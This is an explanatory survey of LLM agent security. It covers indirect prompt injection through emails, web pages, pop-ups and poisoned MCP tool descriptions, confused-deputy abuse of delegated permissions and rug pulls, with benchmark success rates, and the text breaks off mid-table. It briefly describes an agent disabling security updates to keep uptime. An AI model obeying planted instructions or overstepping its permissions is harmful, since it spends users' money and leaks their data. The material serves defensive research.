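# Security vulnerabilities of LLM agents, and why benchmark results do not show deployment risk

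## What is an LLM agent, and what does it add to the security problem of a chat model?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done. People use agents to write and test code, browse websites, deal with customers and sort email, and give them access to files, accounts and sometimes money to do so. A chat model only takes in and returns text, and the person reading it decides what to do next.

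Agent security is the study of how attackers can abuse LLM agents and how to stop them. Much of it concerns attackers who reach the agent only by writing something it will later read, such as a web page or an email. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with attacks built in, to measure how often such attacks succeed. It is harder to judge how much an organisation can learn from a benchmark score about the agent it is about to deploy, and the answer depends on parts of an agent that a chat model lacks.

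Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a standalone model usually has little power to keep lasting state or change other systems, so many of its failures end with the text it produced, unless a person or another program acts on that text. An agent's output, however, can directly edit a file or send a message. The agent then reads the altered file or the reply, so a bad early decision becomes part of the evidence for later ones.

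### The model and its harness

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and control flow. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions.

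Researchers use "scaffold" and "harness" loosely, though. Some keep "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction, on the grounds that a working agent keeps rebuilding its scaffold as it runs. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines the term more strictly, with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. A spending limit in ordinary code would meet the last condition, but a sentence telling the model to spend carefully would not. Researchers also use "harness" for the software that runs a model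 through test tasks and grades it, so an agent benchmark runs the agent's harness inside a test harness.

Bolin (2026), an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent, describes how it works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness performs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each item in the starting prompt has a role that signals how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

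The model can act on a mailbox or a bank account only by writing requests, which the harness carries out or rejects, so the harness is the natural place for hard limits. The model also works only from the text the harness gives it. The context window limits the length of that text, and when it fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may then be lost. A user who said at the start "ask me before you spend more than 100 euros" cannot be sure that the model still has that instruction an hour later.

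### One bill, step by step

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides the loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. As an example with no attack or error, suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email this week. The assistant has a mail tool, a payment tool connected to the user's bank, and a small store of notes from earlier sessions.

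| Stage | What happens | Whose text enters the context | Whose permissions the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The harness gives the model its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the request | The developer's, the tool makers' and the user's | None yet |
| Retrieve | The harness looks up stored notes and finds that household bills go through the joint account | The agent's own, from an earlier session | Its access to the note store |
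| Reason | The model works out that it needs the amount, the payee and the due date | The model's | None |
| Plan | The model sets an order: find the email, read the bill, pay, confirm | The model's | None |
| Choose an action | The model writes a tool call to search the mailbox | The model's | None, until the harness acts on the call |
| Execute | The harness runs the search | Nobody's | The user's, through the mailbox login |
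| Observe | The harness adds the matching email to the context | The electricity company's | None further |
| Choose, execute and observe again | The model requests a payment of 84 euros, the harness submits it and the bank returns a receipt | The model's, then the bank's | The user's, through the bank connection |
| Reflect | The model checks the receipt against the bill, saves a note and reports to the user | The model's | Its access to the note store |

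Not every agent runs all eight stages. Shahriar and colleagues note that simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection. Agents with no store to retrieve from also skip retrieval. The middle stages of the loop usually repeat many times, as they do in this example for the mailbox and then the bank.

As the third column shows, by the time the model requests the payment, its context holds text from the developer, the makers of the tools, the user, an earlier run of the agent and the electricity company, though only the user owns the money. The message attributed to the electricity company may also be from someone else, since anyone who has the user's email address can write to it. The last column is nearly empty while the model reasons and plans, but at execution it contains the user's permissions. The bank then treats the payment request as an instruction from its customer, whatever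 text led the model to make it.

### The loop in seven letters

Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and wrote the agent down as a tuple:

A = ⟨I, P, D, T, M, O, C⟩

- I is inbound context and observations: the request, the email, the receipt.
- P is planning over possible courses of action.
- D is the decision, meaning commitment to one concrete next step or to handing a step to another agent.
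- T is the execution of a tool or some other operation on the environment.
- M is memory, whether it lasts for one task or many.
- O is whatever becomes visible outside: the payment, the message to the user.
- C is coordination with monitors, humans or other agents. If the assistant had to ask the user to approve the payment, the question and the answer would travel through C.

Ling and colleagues fairly call this model semi-formal, since no theorem follows from it. It is useful because it names the transitions between the letters, where they locate the security problem. The email shapes the plan (I→P), the plan yields a decision, the decision becomes a real operation under the user's permissions (D→T), and something about the episode may go into memory (T→M) and shape a plan next month (M→P). Many agents plan and decide in a single passage of text, so the boundary between P and D can be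 hard to find. Keeping the letters separate still lets an investigator ask whether an attack corrupted the agent's reasoning, changed its choice of action, or got through at a point where the harness should have blocked it.

A genuine bill and a forged one take the same route through the tuple. Closing I→P would stop the forgery, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any bill that arrives by email, because its plans could no longer depend on an email's contents. The user wants the email to determine only the amount and probably the payee, but natural language has no built-in way to mark that limit.

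### Where the added risk comes from

From the model Ling and colleagues derive three sources of risk, which they name data-control ambiguity, delegated authority, and persistence and propagation.

Data-control ambiguity means that text an agent reads as data can also act as an instruction. In a conventional program, the developer often knows where input checking ends and privileged execution begins. In an agent, the user's goals, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's own intermediate notes are all natural language. The roles Bolin describes mark some of these differences, but a role only signals how much weight to give a text, and the model still has to apply that signal correctly. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this ambiguity by planting instructions in content the agent will read. A chat model that summarises an email is open to the same attack, but the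 result would be a misleading summary.

Delegated authority is the set of permissions, belonging to a user or an organisation, that an agent uses when it acts. These permissions can be very broad. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. Users can narrow this through permission settings, either by requiring their approval for each command or by having a separate classifier model block risky ones. Claude Code can also undo its file edits from saved copies, but it cannot undo actions on remote systems, such as database changes or bank transfers.

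An attacker who manipulates an agent can use permissions that only the agent holds. Security engineers call this pattern, in which someone with few rights exploits a trusted program that has many, a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates it with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted identity. The damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than on the importance of the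 compromised tool, so the agencies stress keeping those permissions small.

Through persistence and propagation, one mistake can affect later tasks and other agents. Suppose the assistant pays a bill and saves the payee's account number, which it took from an email. Next month it retrieves the number as its own note, and the email is no longer in the context. If the number was false, the agent now treats it as already verified. The same can happen when one agent passes a summary to another that never saw the original message. Harm may therefore occur long after the attacker's text has gone, in a task with no visible connection to it.

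Computer security has dealt with excessive permissions and corrupted records for decades. The new problem is that a program with real permissions takes its direction from free text, some of it written by strangers. Many in the field seem to agree. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that agents bring novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. NIST limited its request to systems whose actions make persistent changes outside themselves, which excluded chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously. The bill-paying assistant would be close to that boundary without its payment tool, because it could still mislead its user about a bill but could not pay one.

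### What the attacker can reach, know and want

Calling an agent secure means little without saying against whom. According to Shahriar and colleagues, a threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access, and what the system treats as trusted. NIST's broader taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) likewise sorts attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge.

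Researchers usually classify attackers by their level of access to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can only query the model and read its replies. An attacker with gray-box access also knows part of the set-up, for example how the tools are formatted or what the system prompt contains. White-box access includes the model's weights or gradients. These levels don't cover all the ways to attack an agent, because an attacker may also be able to write to the agent's memory, control one of its tools, send it messages as a fellow agent, or publish content that it will retrieve.

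The bill-paying assistant could face different attackers. One is a stranger who can send an email, knows nothing about the assistant and wants a payment. Another runs the service behind the payment tool and can return any result to the agent at any time. A design that stops the stranger may do nothing about the tool operator. The stranger has less than black-box access to this assistant, because they cannot query it or see its replies. Shahriar and colleagues count attacks that require no model access as a separate category.

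The attacker can also be the agent's user. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks a software-patching agent to delete firewall logs in addition to its routine work. The agent complies because its file permissions allow it.

Agents also do damage with no attacker present. The same guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. NIST's notice separates such cases, in which an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective, from adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. Agent security in the narrower sense covers an assistant that pays a forged bill because of something the forger wrote, but not one that pays the electricity bill twice because it misread the receipt. Surveys draw this line differently. Baek and colleagues include misaligned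 behaviour where an attacker induces, implants or can exploit it, while Shahriar and colleagues count some cases of agents gaming their objectives as threats in their own right.

Shahriar and colleagues also sort threats by origin. An inherited threat carries over unchanged from the base model to the agent. An amplified threat also begins in the base model, but the harness makes it more effective. An agent-native threat exists only because of the harness. The usual measure for all three is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack reaches the goal that the test defines.

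## How can content an agent reads change what it does?

A stranger who can reach the bill-paying assistant only by email can still put text in the same context as the user's request. Suppose the stranger sends a message that looks like a bill but also instructs any assistant reading it to forward the user's other invoices to an outside address. When the user asks the assistant to pay this week's bill, the mailbox search returns the message, and the model generates its next step from everything in the context, including the planted instruction. If the model includes that instruction in its plan, its next tool call will be to forward the invoices. The call is well-formed and uses a tool the assistant is allowed to use, so the harness sends the invoices from the user's own account.

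This is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the attacker is the person typing to the model. The stranger didn't need a stolen password or a software bug, but the attack could still have failed at several points: the model might have ignored the sentence, or tried to obey it and got the tool call wrong, or the harness might have rejected the request. *AgentHijack* (2026) measured such failures for injections carried by images, using agents that operate a desktop. The images often changed what the model wrote. Many of the changed outputs never became executed actions, but some did and altered the test machines.

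### The first demonstrations

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that once a model retrieves outside text, the distinction between data and instructions becomes less clear, and processing a retrieved document becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

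Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion engines and applications they had built. Bing Chat had a browser sidebar that could read the page a user had open, and text on that page could steer its answers even when the user could not see the text. Given only a goal by the attacker, the model sometimes worked out how to persuade the user or what to search for. The researchers reported individual cases but no success rates, so their work shows that the attack was possible on products of early 2023, but not how often it worked.

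### Who can write to what

Shahriar and colleagues use the term "entry point" for a specific channel through which an attacker can reach an agent. The main entry points for planted text differ mostly in who can write to them.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, anyone who can post a comment or review there, and sometimes anyone who buys advertising space | The agent has to visit the page |
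| Emails | Anyone who has the address | The agent has to open the message |
| Shared documents and chat messages | Colleagues, guests and anyone else with access to the workspace | Usually an account or an invitation |
| Passages retrieved from a stored collection | Anyone who can add or edit documents in the collection, including outside authors if it holds copies of public pages | The passage has to match a query |
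| Tool results | The tool's operator, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | The agent has to call the tool |
| Code repositories | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and on many public projects anyone who opens an issue | The agent has to work with that code or read that issue |

These entry points overlap. An email reaches the model as the output of a mail tool, and a search tool run by a reputable company returns pages written by strangers. An organisation that has vetted a tool's operator therefore still knows little about the text the tool will return. Attackers can also add text to a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool.

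*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these channels using copies of a web forum, a workplace chat and a file-sharing service. The attacker could write only where ordinary users can. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent. When the attacker wanted to steal a file, no agent completed the theft after reading a forum post or a shared document. After reading a chat message, agents completed it in 3% to 33% of cases, where a case counted if any of three attempts succeeded.

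Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may give more weight to a direct message than to a public comment. But sending a file is also normal and easy in a chat program, and this probably explains much of the gap. On the forum and the file-sharing service, the agents still attempted the theft in 8% to 88% of cases but failed to finish it.

### Instructions the task needs

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the defence web developers use against SQL injection. In that attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command. David C points out that a language model has no separate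 route for data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers who want to strip every instruction out of outside text before the model sees it therefore cannot rely on a similar separation.

A filter has to judge text by its meaning, and much of the text an agent reads contains instructions that it should follow. In the benchmark that Liao and colleagues built, users ask the agent to install unfamiliar software or configure a system using directions from a forum, a chat or a shared file. The planted text is written to look like one more step in those directions. An agent could avoid the attack by ignoring every instruction on the page, but then it could not do the task.

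Blocking known phrases works no better, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Liao and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, which are more sophisticated defences, on 50 of their high-risk cases. The best variant detected 30% of the injections.

### Ranking sources by role

Since the harness can't clean the text, developers train models to weigh it by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed ranking the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then text from tools and websites. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the goals and rules set above it. The model should not follow a "misaligned" instruction, which opposes those goals and rules or has nothing to do with them. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user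 asks, but it should not become a gardening adviser.

To teach a model to follow aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach it to ignore misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. This improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% against types of attack left out of the training. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

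"The Instruction Hierarchy" acknowledges that a model which never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but be much less useful. It nevertheless describes training a model to ignore all instructions in web pages and tool results, and leaves a more selective approach to later work. An agent trained this way would be of little use for an installation that relies on instructions from a forum.

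A newer OpenAI paper, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), *IH-Challenge*, gives the rule a formal statement. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses permitted by the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest rank. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role narrows the options left by the roles above it, and the model ignores an instruction that would leave no options. Taken literally, this rule excludes only instructions that conflict with those from higher roles. An assistant can pay the electricity bill and also forward the invoices, so the rule doesn't exclude a planted instruction to forward them unless the developer or the user has forbidden it. The broader definition from Wallace and colleagues does exclude that instruction, because it is unrelated to the task. Neither version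 helps against a forged bill with a false account number, because the user asked the assistant to pay the account named on the bill.

Ranking also depends on the harness labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training makes a model give more influence to any text with a privileged label. If the harness mistakenly gives a stranger's text that label, the training makes the model give more influence to the stranger's text.

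Even with correct labels, the model has to identify where each instruction came from, resolve any conflict between them and act on the result. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found that the point of failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the context. In one type of failure, the model worked out in its reasoning which instruction to follow, and got this right, but broke that instruction in its final response.

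More ranks make the task much harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with two ranks, such as protecting a system prompt from a user. On the benchmark in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the thirteen models tested, scored 42.7%. The benchmark's own checks suggest that at least 80% is attainable. An agent that takes text from a developer, a user, several colleagues and a dozen tools could easily need more than two ranks.

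The most direct evidence on why labels fail comes from models' internal activations. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the labels of five different roles in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's activations. Because each passage had the same wording under every label, the classifier could learn only how the label affected the activations.

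Ye and colleagues next applied the classifier to text written in the style of a user but labelled as a tool result. In three of the models, it gave a probability of 79% to 88% that the text was the user's, despite the label. Style and label evidently both affect the model's internal representation of who is speaking, and style affects it more. An attacker who plants text controls its style but not its label, which the harness sets.

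This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents operate software as a person does, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, so anything visible on the screen can carry a prompt injection. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study mainly of OpenAI's Operator, traced such agents' weaknesses to their design more than to any one model.

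The agent keeps no record of where a piece of text came from (its provenance), so a line from a forum comment can count as much as one from the user. It also plans from a screenshot without checking that a button does what its label says or that the page has stayed the same since the screenshot, so a click may not do what the agent expects. The agent works inside the user's session, with access to every account the user is logged in to, and its clicks look the same as the user's to the websites it visits.

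All three mattered in one test. Jones and colleagues asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The visible button for entering lay over a hidden element from another site. Operator clicked it without asking for confirmation, which submitted a simulated payment under the user's login. The page contained no instruction that contradicted the user's, so a model with a perfect instruction hierarchy would have clicked too. Jones and colleagues reported no success rates. They had told OpenAI about the problems, and OpenAI has since added mitigations to Operator.

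Attackers can target an agent through what appears on its screen. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) showed pop-ups to agents built on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the agents worked on easy desktop and web tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. Telling them to ignore pop-ups helped little.

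That average assumes the attacker knows the user's request and can tailor the pop-up to it. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the rate fell to about a third. GPT-4 Turbo, working on desktop tasks from screenshots alone, clicked a generic virus warning in 90% of steps, while GPT-4o did so in only 1% of steps on web tasks. The clicks had no further effect in the test, so the 86% figure measures distraction rather than completed harm.

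Zhang, Zhong and colleagues followed the attack further in a November 2026 test, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their pop-ups read like routine notices, such as an expired session or a check that the visitor is human, and the button's harmful destination appeared only in the page's code. They counted an agent as compromised if it requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in page or granted the attacker's site a permission. Without defences, this happened in 92% of runs for an agent that saw only screenshots and in 89% for one that also received a list of the page's clickable elements. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial agents.

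Several defences that stopped nearly all pop-ups with openly malicious text did almost nothing against these. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It blocked every attack, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent. The detector had apparently learned to flag the notices themselves, which are common on legitimate sites.

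The closest comparison for stronger models is a later round of tests by Liao and colleagues, in which the attacker could only post text. On 50 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) carried out the attacker's goal in 83% of the cases that could be scored, and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) did so in 50%. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reached 50%, though in 15 of its 50 cases it never found the page with the injection. Opus 4.5 was better at navigating and at finishing tasks, which also helped the attacker. Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in 25 cases, compared with 3 for Opus 4.5. Liao and colleagues chose the tasks on which earlier agents had been fooled most often, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in everyday use.

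Operator carried out the attack in 10% of the same tasks. It often stopped to warn the user or ask permission, and Liao and colleagues assumed the user would then refuse. The rate was 42% with a user who approves everything.

### Inherent flaw or trainable weakness?

David C thinks the flaw is built into language models. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Detection, training and marking text as data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully stopped in the way SQL injection can be. CyberScoop reports that some AI companies have said much the same.

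Ye and colleagues provide some empirical support for this view. They distinguish between a model resisting an injection because it identifies the text as a tool result and because the text resembles attacks it saw in training. Only the first kind of resistance would work against new wording, and they interpret the evidence as showing that current defences rely mostly on the second.

Guo and colleagues are more hopeful. They trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept inventing new conflicting instructions during training. Across 16 tests, the trained model kept to the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to it, it did so in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%. Its chat answers became slightly worse, and their win rate against those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. Changes to the models themselves might achieve more.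 Wallace and colleagues suggested building the role of each text into the model's internal representation of it, instead of relying on labels around the text.

The next-token argument shows that nothing in a current model guarantees the separation of data from instructions. Neither that argument nor the measurements by Ye and colleagues, which cover only existing models, show how far training could lower the error rate. But about 12% of the human attacks still worked on GPT-5-Mini after training designed for this problem. That rate might be tolerable in an assistant that only drafts replies for its user to check, but it is far too high in one that can make payments. Even a much lower rate would be a poor safeguard if strangers can send as many emails as they like.

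David C therefore advises organisations to limit what a successful injection can do, using ordinary code that does not depend on the model, and not to use language models at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He endorses a rule from a social media discussion: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The Record reported that one of the rule's proponents conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under this rule, the bill-paying assistant could read an email from the electricity company but could not then pay the bill, because the company has no right to move money out of the user's account.

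## What do tools, connectors and permissions add?

The bill-paying assistant can move money only because its user connected it to a payment tool. The connection gives the assistant the user's authority at the bank. It also puts text written by the tool's maker into the model's context before the user asks for anything.

### From description to action

When a session starts, the harness gathers a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema for the parameters it accepts, such as a payee and an amount. The model picks a tool by its name and description and fills in the parameters. The harness then runs the call with the user's credentials.

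Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, write the model's input as

(p ⊕ T, q, O)

where p is the system prompt, T is the list of tools joined to it, q is the user's request and O is the series of results so far. A malicious supplier adds its own tools, Tᵐ, which turns the first term into p ⊕ T ⊕ Tᵐ. An email with a planted instruction belongs to O and has no effect until the agent opens it. An instruction in a tool's description is present for every request, including requests that have nothing to do with that tool. In this set-up it is also part of the system prompt, the text that models learn to obey most.

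Each step accepts something without checking it. The model treats a tool's description as an accurate account of what its code does, and treats a tool with a familiar name as the one it normally refers to. It also tends to supply whatever parameters a tool requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 with tools that requested unnecessary information, and the agents supplied it in 76.5% of cases on average. The harness treats a well-formed call as reflecting the user's wishes, and the bank treats requests from the harness the same way.

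### The confused deputy

An assistant that pays a forged bill is a confused deputy, because it has the right to move the user's money and the stranger who sent the bill does not. The bank's permission check works as designed, but it verifies only that the assistant may make payments. To stop the attack, it would also have to verify whose text led to the payment, and an ordinary tool call has no field for that.

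*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this pattern. It gave agents the legitimate tools of a real service plus one "poisoned" tool, whose description contained a harmful instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm, for example to read a private key or send an email to the wrong address. The poisoned tool never ran. An organisation could therefore give a new tool no permissions and still have its private key exposed, because the file-reading tool already had access to it.

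### MCP and third-party tools

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, replaced these connectors with a common format. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and the application running the agent (the host) connects to it and reads its tool list. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard.

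MCP makes it easy to add tools from strangers but does not vet those tools. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to the specification, the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, and whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers is responsible for enforcing them.

Framework builders have mostly left it to others to check tool descriptions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, and found that none checked a tool's description before passing it to the model. They filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit replied that the host should review tool calls, and LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should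 pass information on unchanged. Microsoft answered that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes Haystack, took a similar view but promised to clarify its documentation.

Each reply is defensible, since a library that rewrote descriptions could break working tools. But together the replies leave users to do the checking, and users often cannot see what the model and server send each other.

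Checking a tool's description once is also not enough, because the server's operator can change it later. Researchers call this a "rug pull". For example, a user could approve a currency converter in March, and its operator could add an instruction about payments to the description in April. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a digital fingerprint of each description at approval and raising an alarm if it changes. None of the frameworks did this. The fingerprint would still not detect a change in the tool's code, which only the operator can see on a remote server.

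They also wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine just contained instructions to use a related tool instead, which is normal in a tool description. A scanner thus has the same difficulty as a filter for web pages. In some of the scenarios the scanner missed, the description was clean and the instruction was elsewhere.

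Vetting tools one at a time also misses the danger of combining them. A tool that reads files and a tool that posts to a website may both be harmless alone, but an agent with both can publish a private file. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, call one version of this problem "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". Zhang, Li and colleagues tested an attack that used two tools. The first was harmless itself but directed the agent to the second, which asked for information it did not need. The attack succeeded in 53.75% of cases.

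Many agents also accept plugins, which bundle extensions, and skills, which package instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular kind of job. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so an attacker who controls the skill does not need to disguise commands as data. *Clawdrain* (2026), which concerns attacks that waste an agent's computing budget through skills for the OpenClaw agent, finds little evidence in earlier work of how such attacks play out in deployment.

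### Three benchmarks of malicious tools

MCPTox uses 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Its current version has 1,348 test cases, while an earlier one had 1,312. Wang and colleagues tested 20 model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier, and attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases.

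Attacks that changed a single value in a call the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks designed to make the agent perform an unrelated action succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on how they were triggered. Wang and colleagues graded the calls that models wrote, not their consequences. They also counted an attack as successful only if the harm came from a legitimate tool. In 18.9% of the attacks counted as failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which few organisations would regard as safe.

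Wang and colleagues also tested planted instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts the attack in a tool's result, by moving them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, the moved instructions almost never worked, while attacks written for tool descriptions succeeded in up to 41.8% of cases. An agent's resistance to attacks at one entry point is therefore poor evidence of its resistance at another.

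MSB has 2,000 cases and twelve attack types. It runs real tools, then checks the agent's workspace for effects such as a changed file. The average attack success rate was 40.35%. GPT-5's was 37.17%, but it varied widely by attack type. Attacks that disguised a tool's result as a message from the user succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.33% of cases, while it gave tools unneeded information in 98.75%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues combine security and usefulness in a score they call net resilient performance:

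NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

Performance under attack (PUA) is another name for utility under attack. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly equal scores, 28.7% and 29.8%, on a measure that combines task completion with resistance to attacks. But attacks succeeded against the Llama model in 23% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 59%. GPT-4o-mini made up the difference by completing nearly twice as many tasks. For an agent with access to a bank account, completed tasks do not make up for stolen money, so task completion and attack success rates are more useful when reported separately.

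In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models on 245 tasks, each with one of 20 kinds of attack. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Some of the attacks assume a very powerful attacker who can alter messages inside the host. These succeeded in 81.94% of cases on average, which is unsurprising, because a model has little basis for distinguishing a forged request from a real one if the harness delivers both as the user's.

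A safety prompt placed before the user's request lowered the overall attack success rate only from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. It reduced credential theft and malicious code execution by about 21 percentage points each, but attacks in which a malicious tool had a name similar to a trusted one succeeded about 9 points more often. A general warning may help a model recognise an openly dangerous request, but it doesn't identify which of two similarly named tools is genuine.

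Smaller tests on models of the same period had similar results. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 attack types on the Claude, OpenAI and Cursor platforms, and reports successful compromises on every attack surface. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), poisoned descriptions worked on GPT-4o in 98% to 100% of runs across three categories of harm. GPT-4o still completed the user's own command at least 99% of the time, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would not have noticed the attack.

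### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Results from all three benchmarks suggest that models that are better at using tools are also more vulnerable to attack. The usual explanation is that carrying out an attacker's instruction is itself a tool-using task, so a model that is good at such tasks is also good at carrying out the attack. Zong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between task success and resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model they tried, including from 14.0% to 41.8% for Qwen3-8B.

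Even in the 2025 data, more capable models were not always more vulnerable. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8B. In MSB, GPT-5 completed more tasks under attack than GPT-4o-mini (84% versus 72%), and far fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.

Shaikh and Montaruli provide the best check on newer models. In July 2026 they ran 18 models through the eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface, with 45 attack scenarios. The attacker controlled one MCP server and mostly wanted to steal a planted secret. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. For the developers with more than one model in the test, the rates were:

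| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
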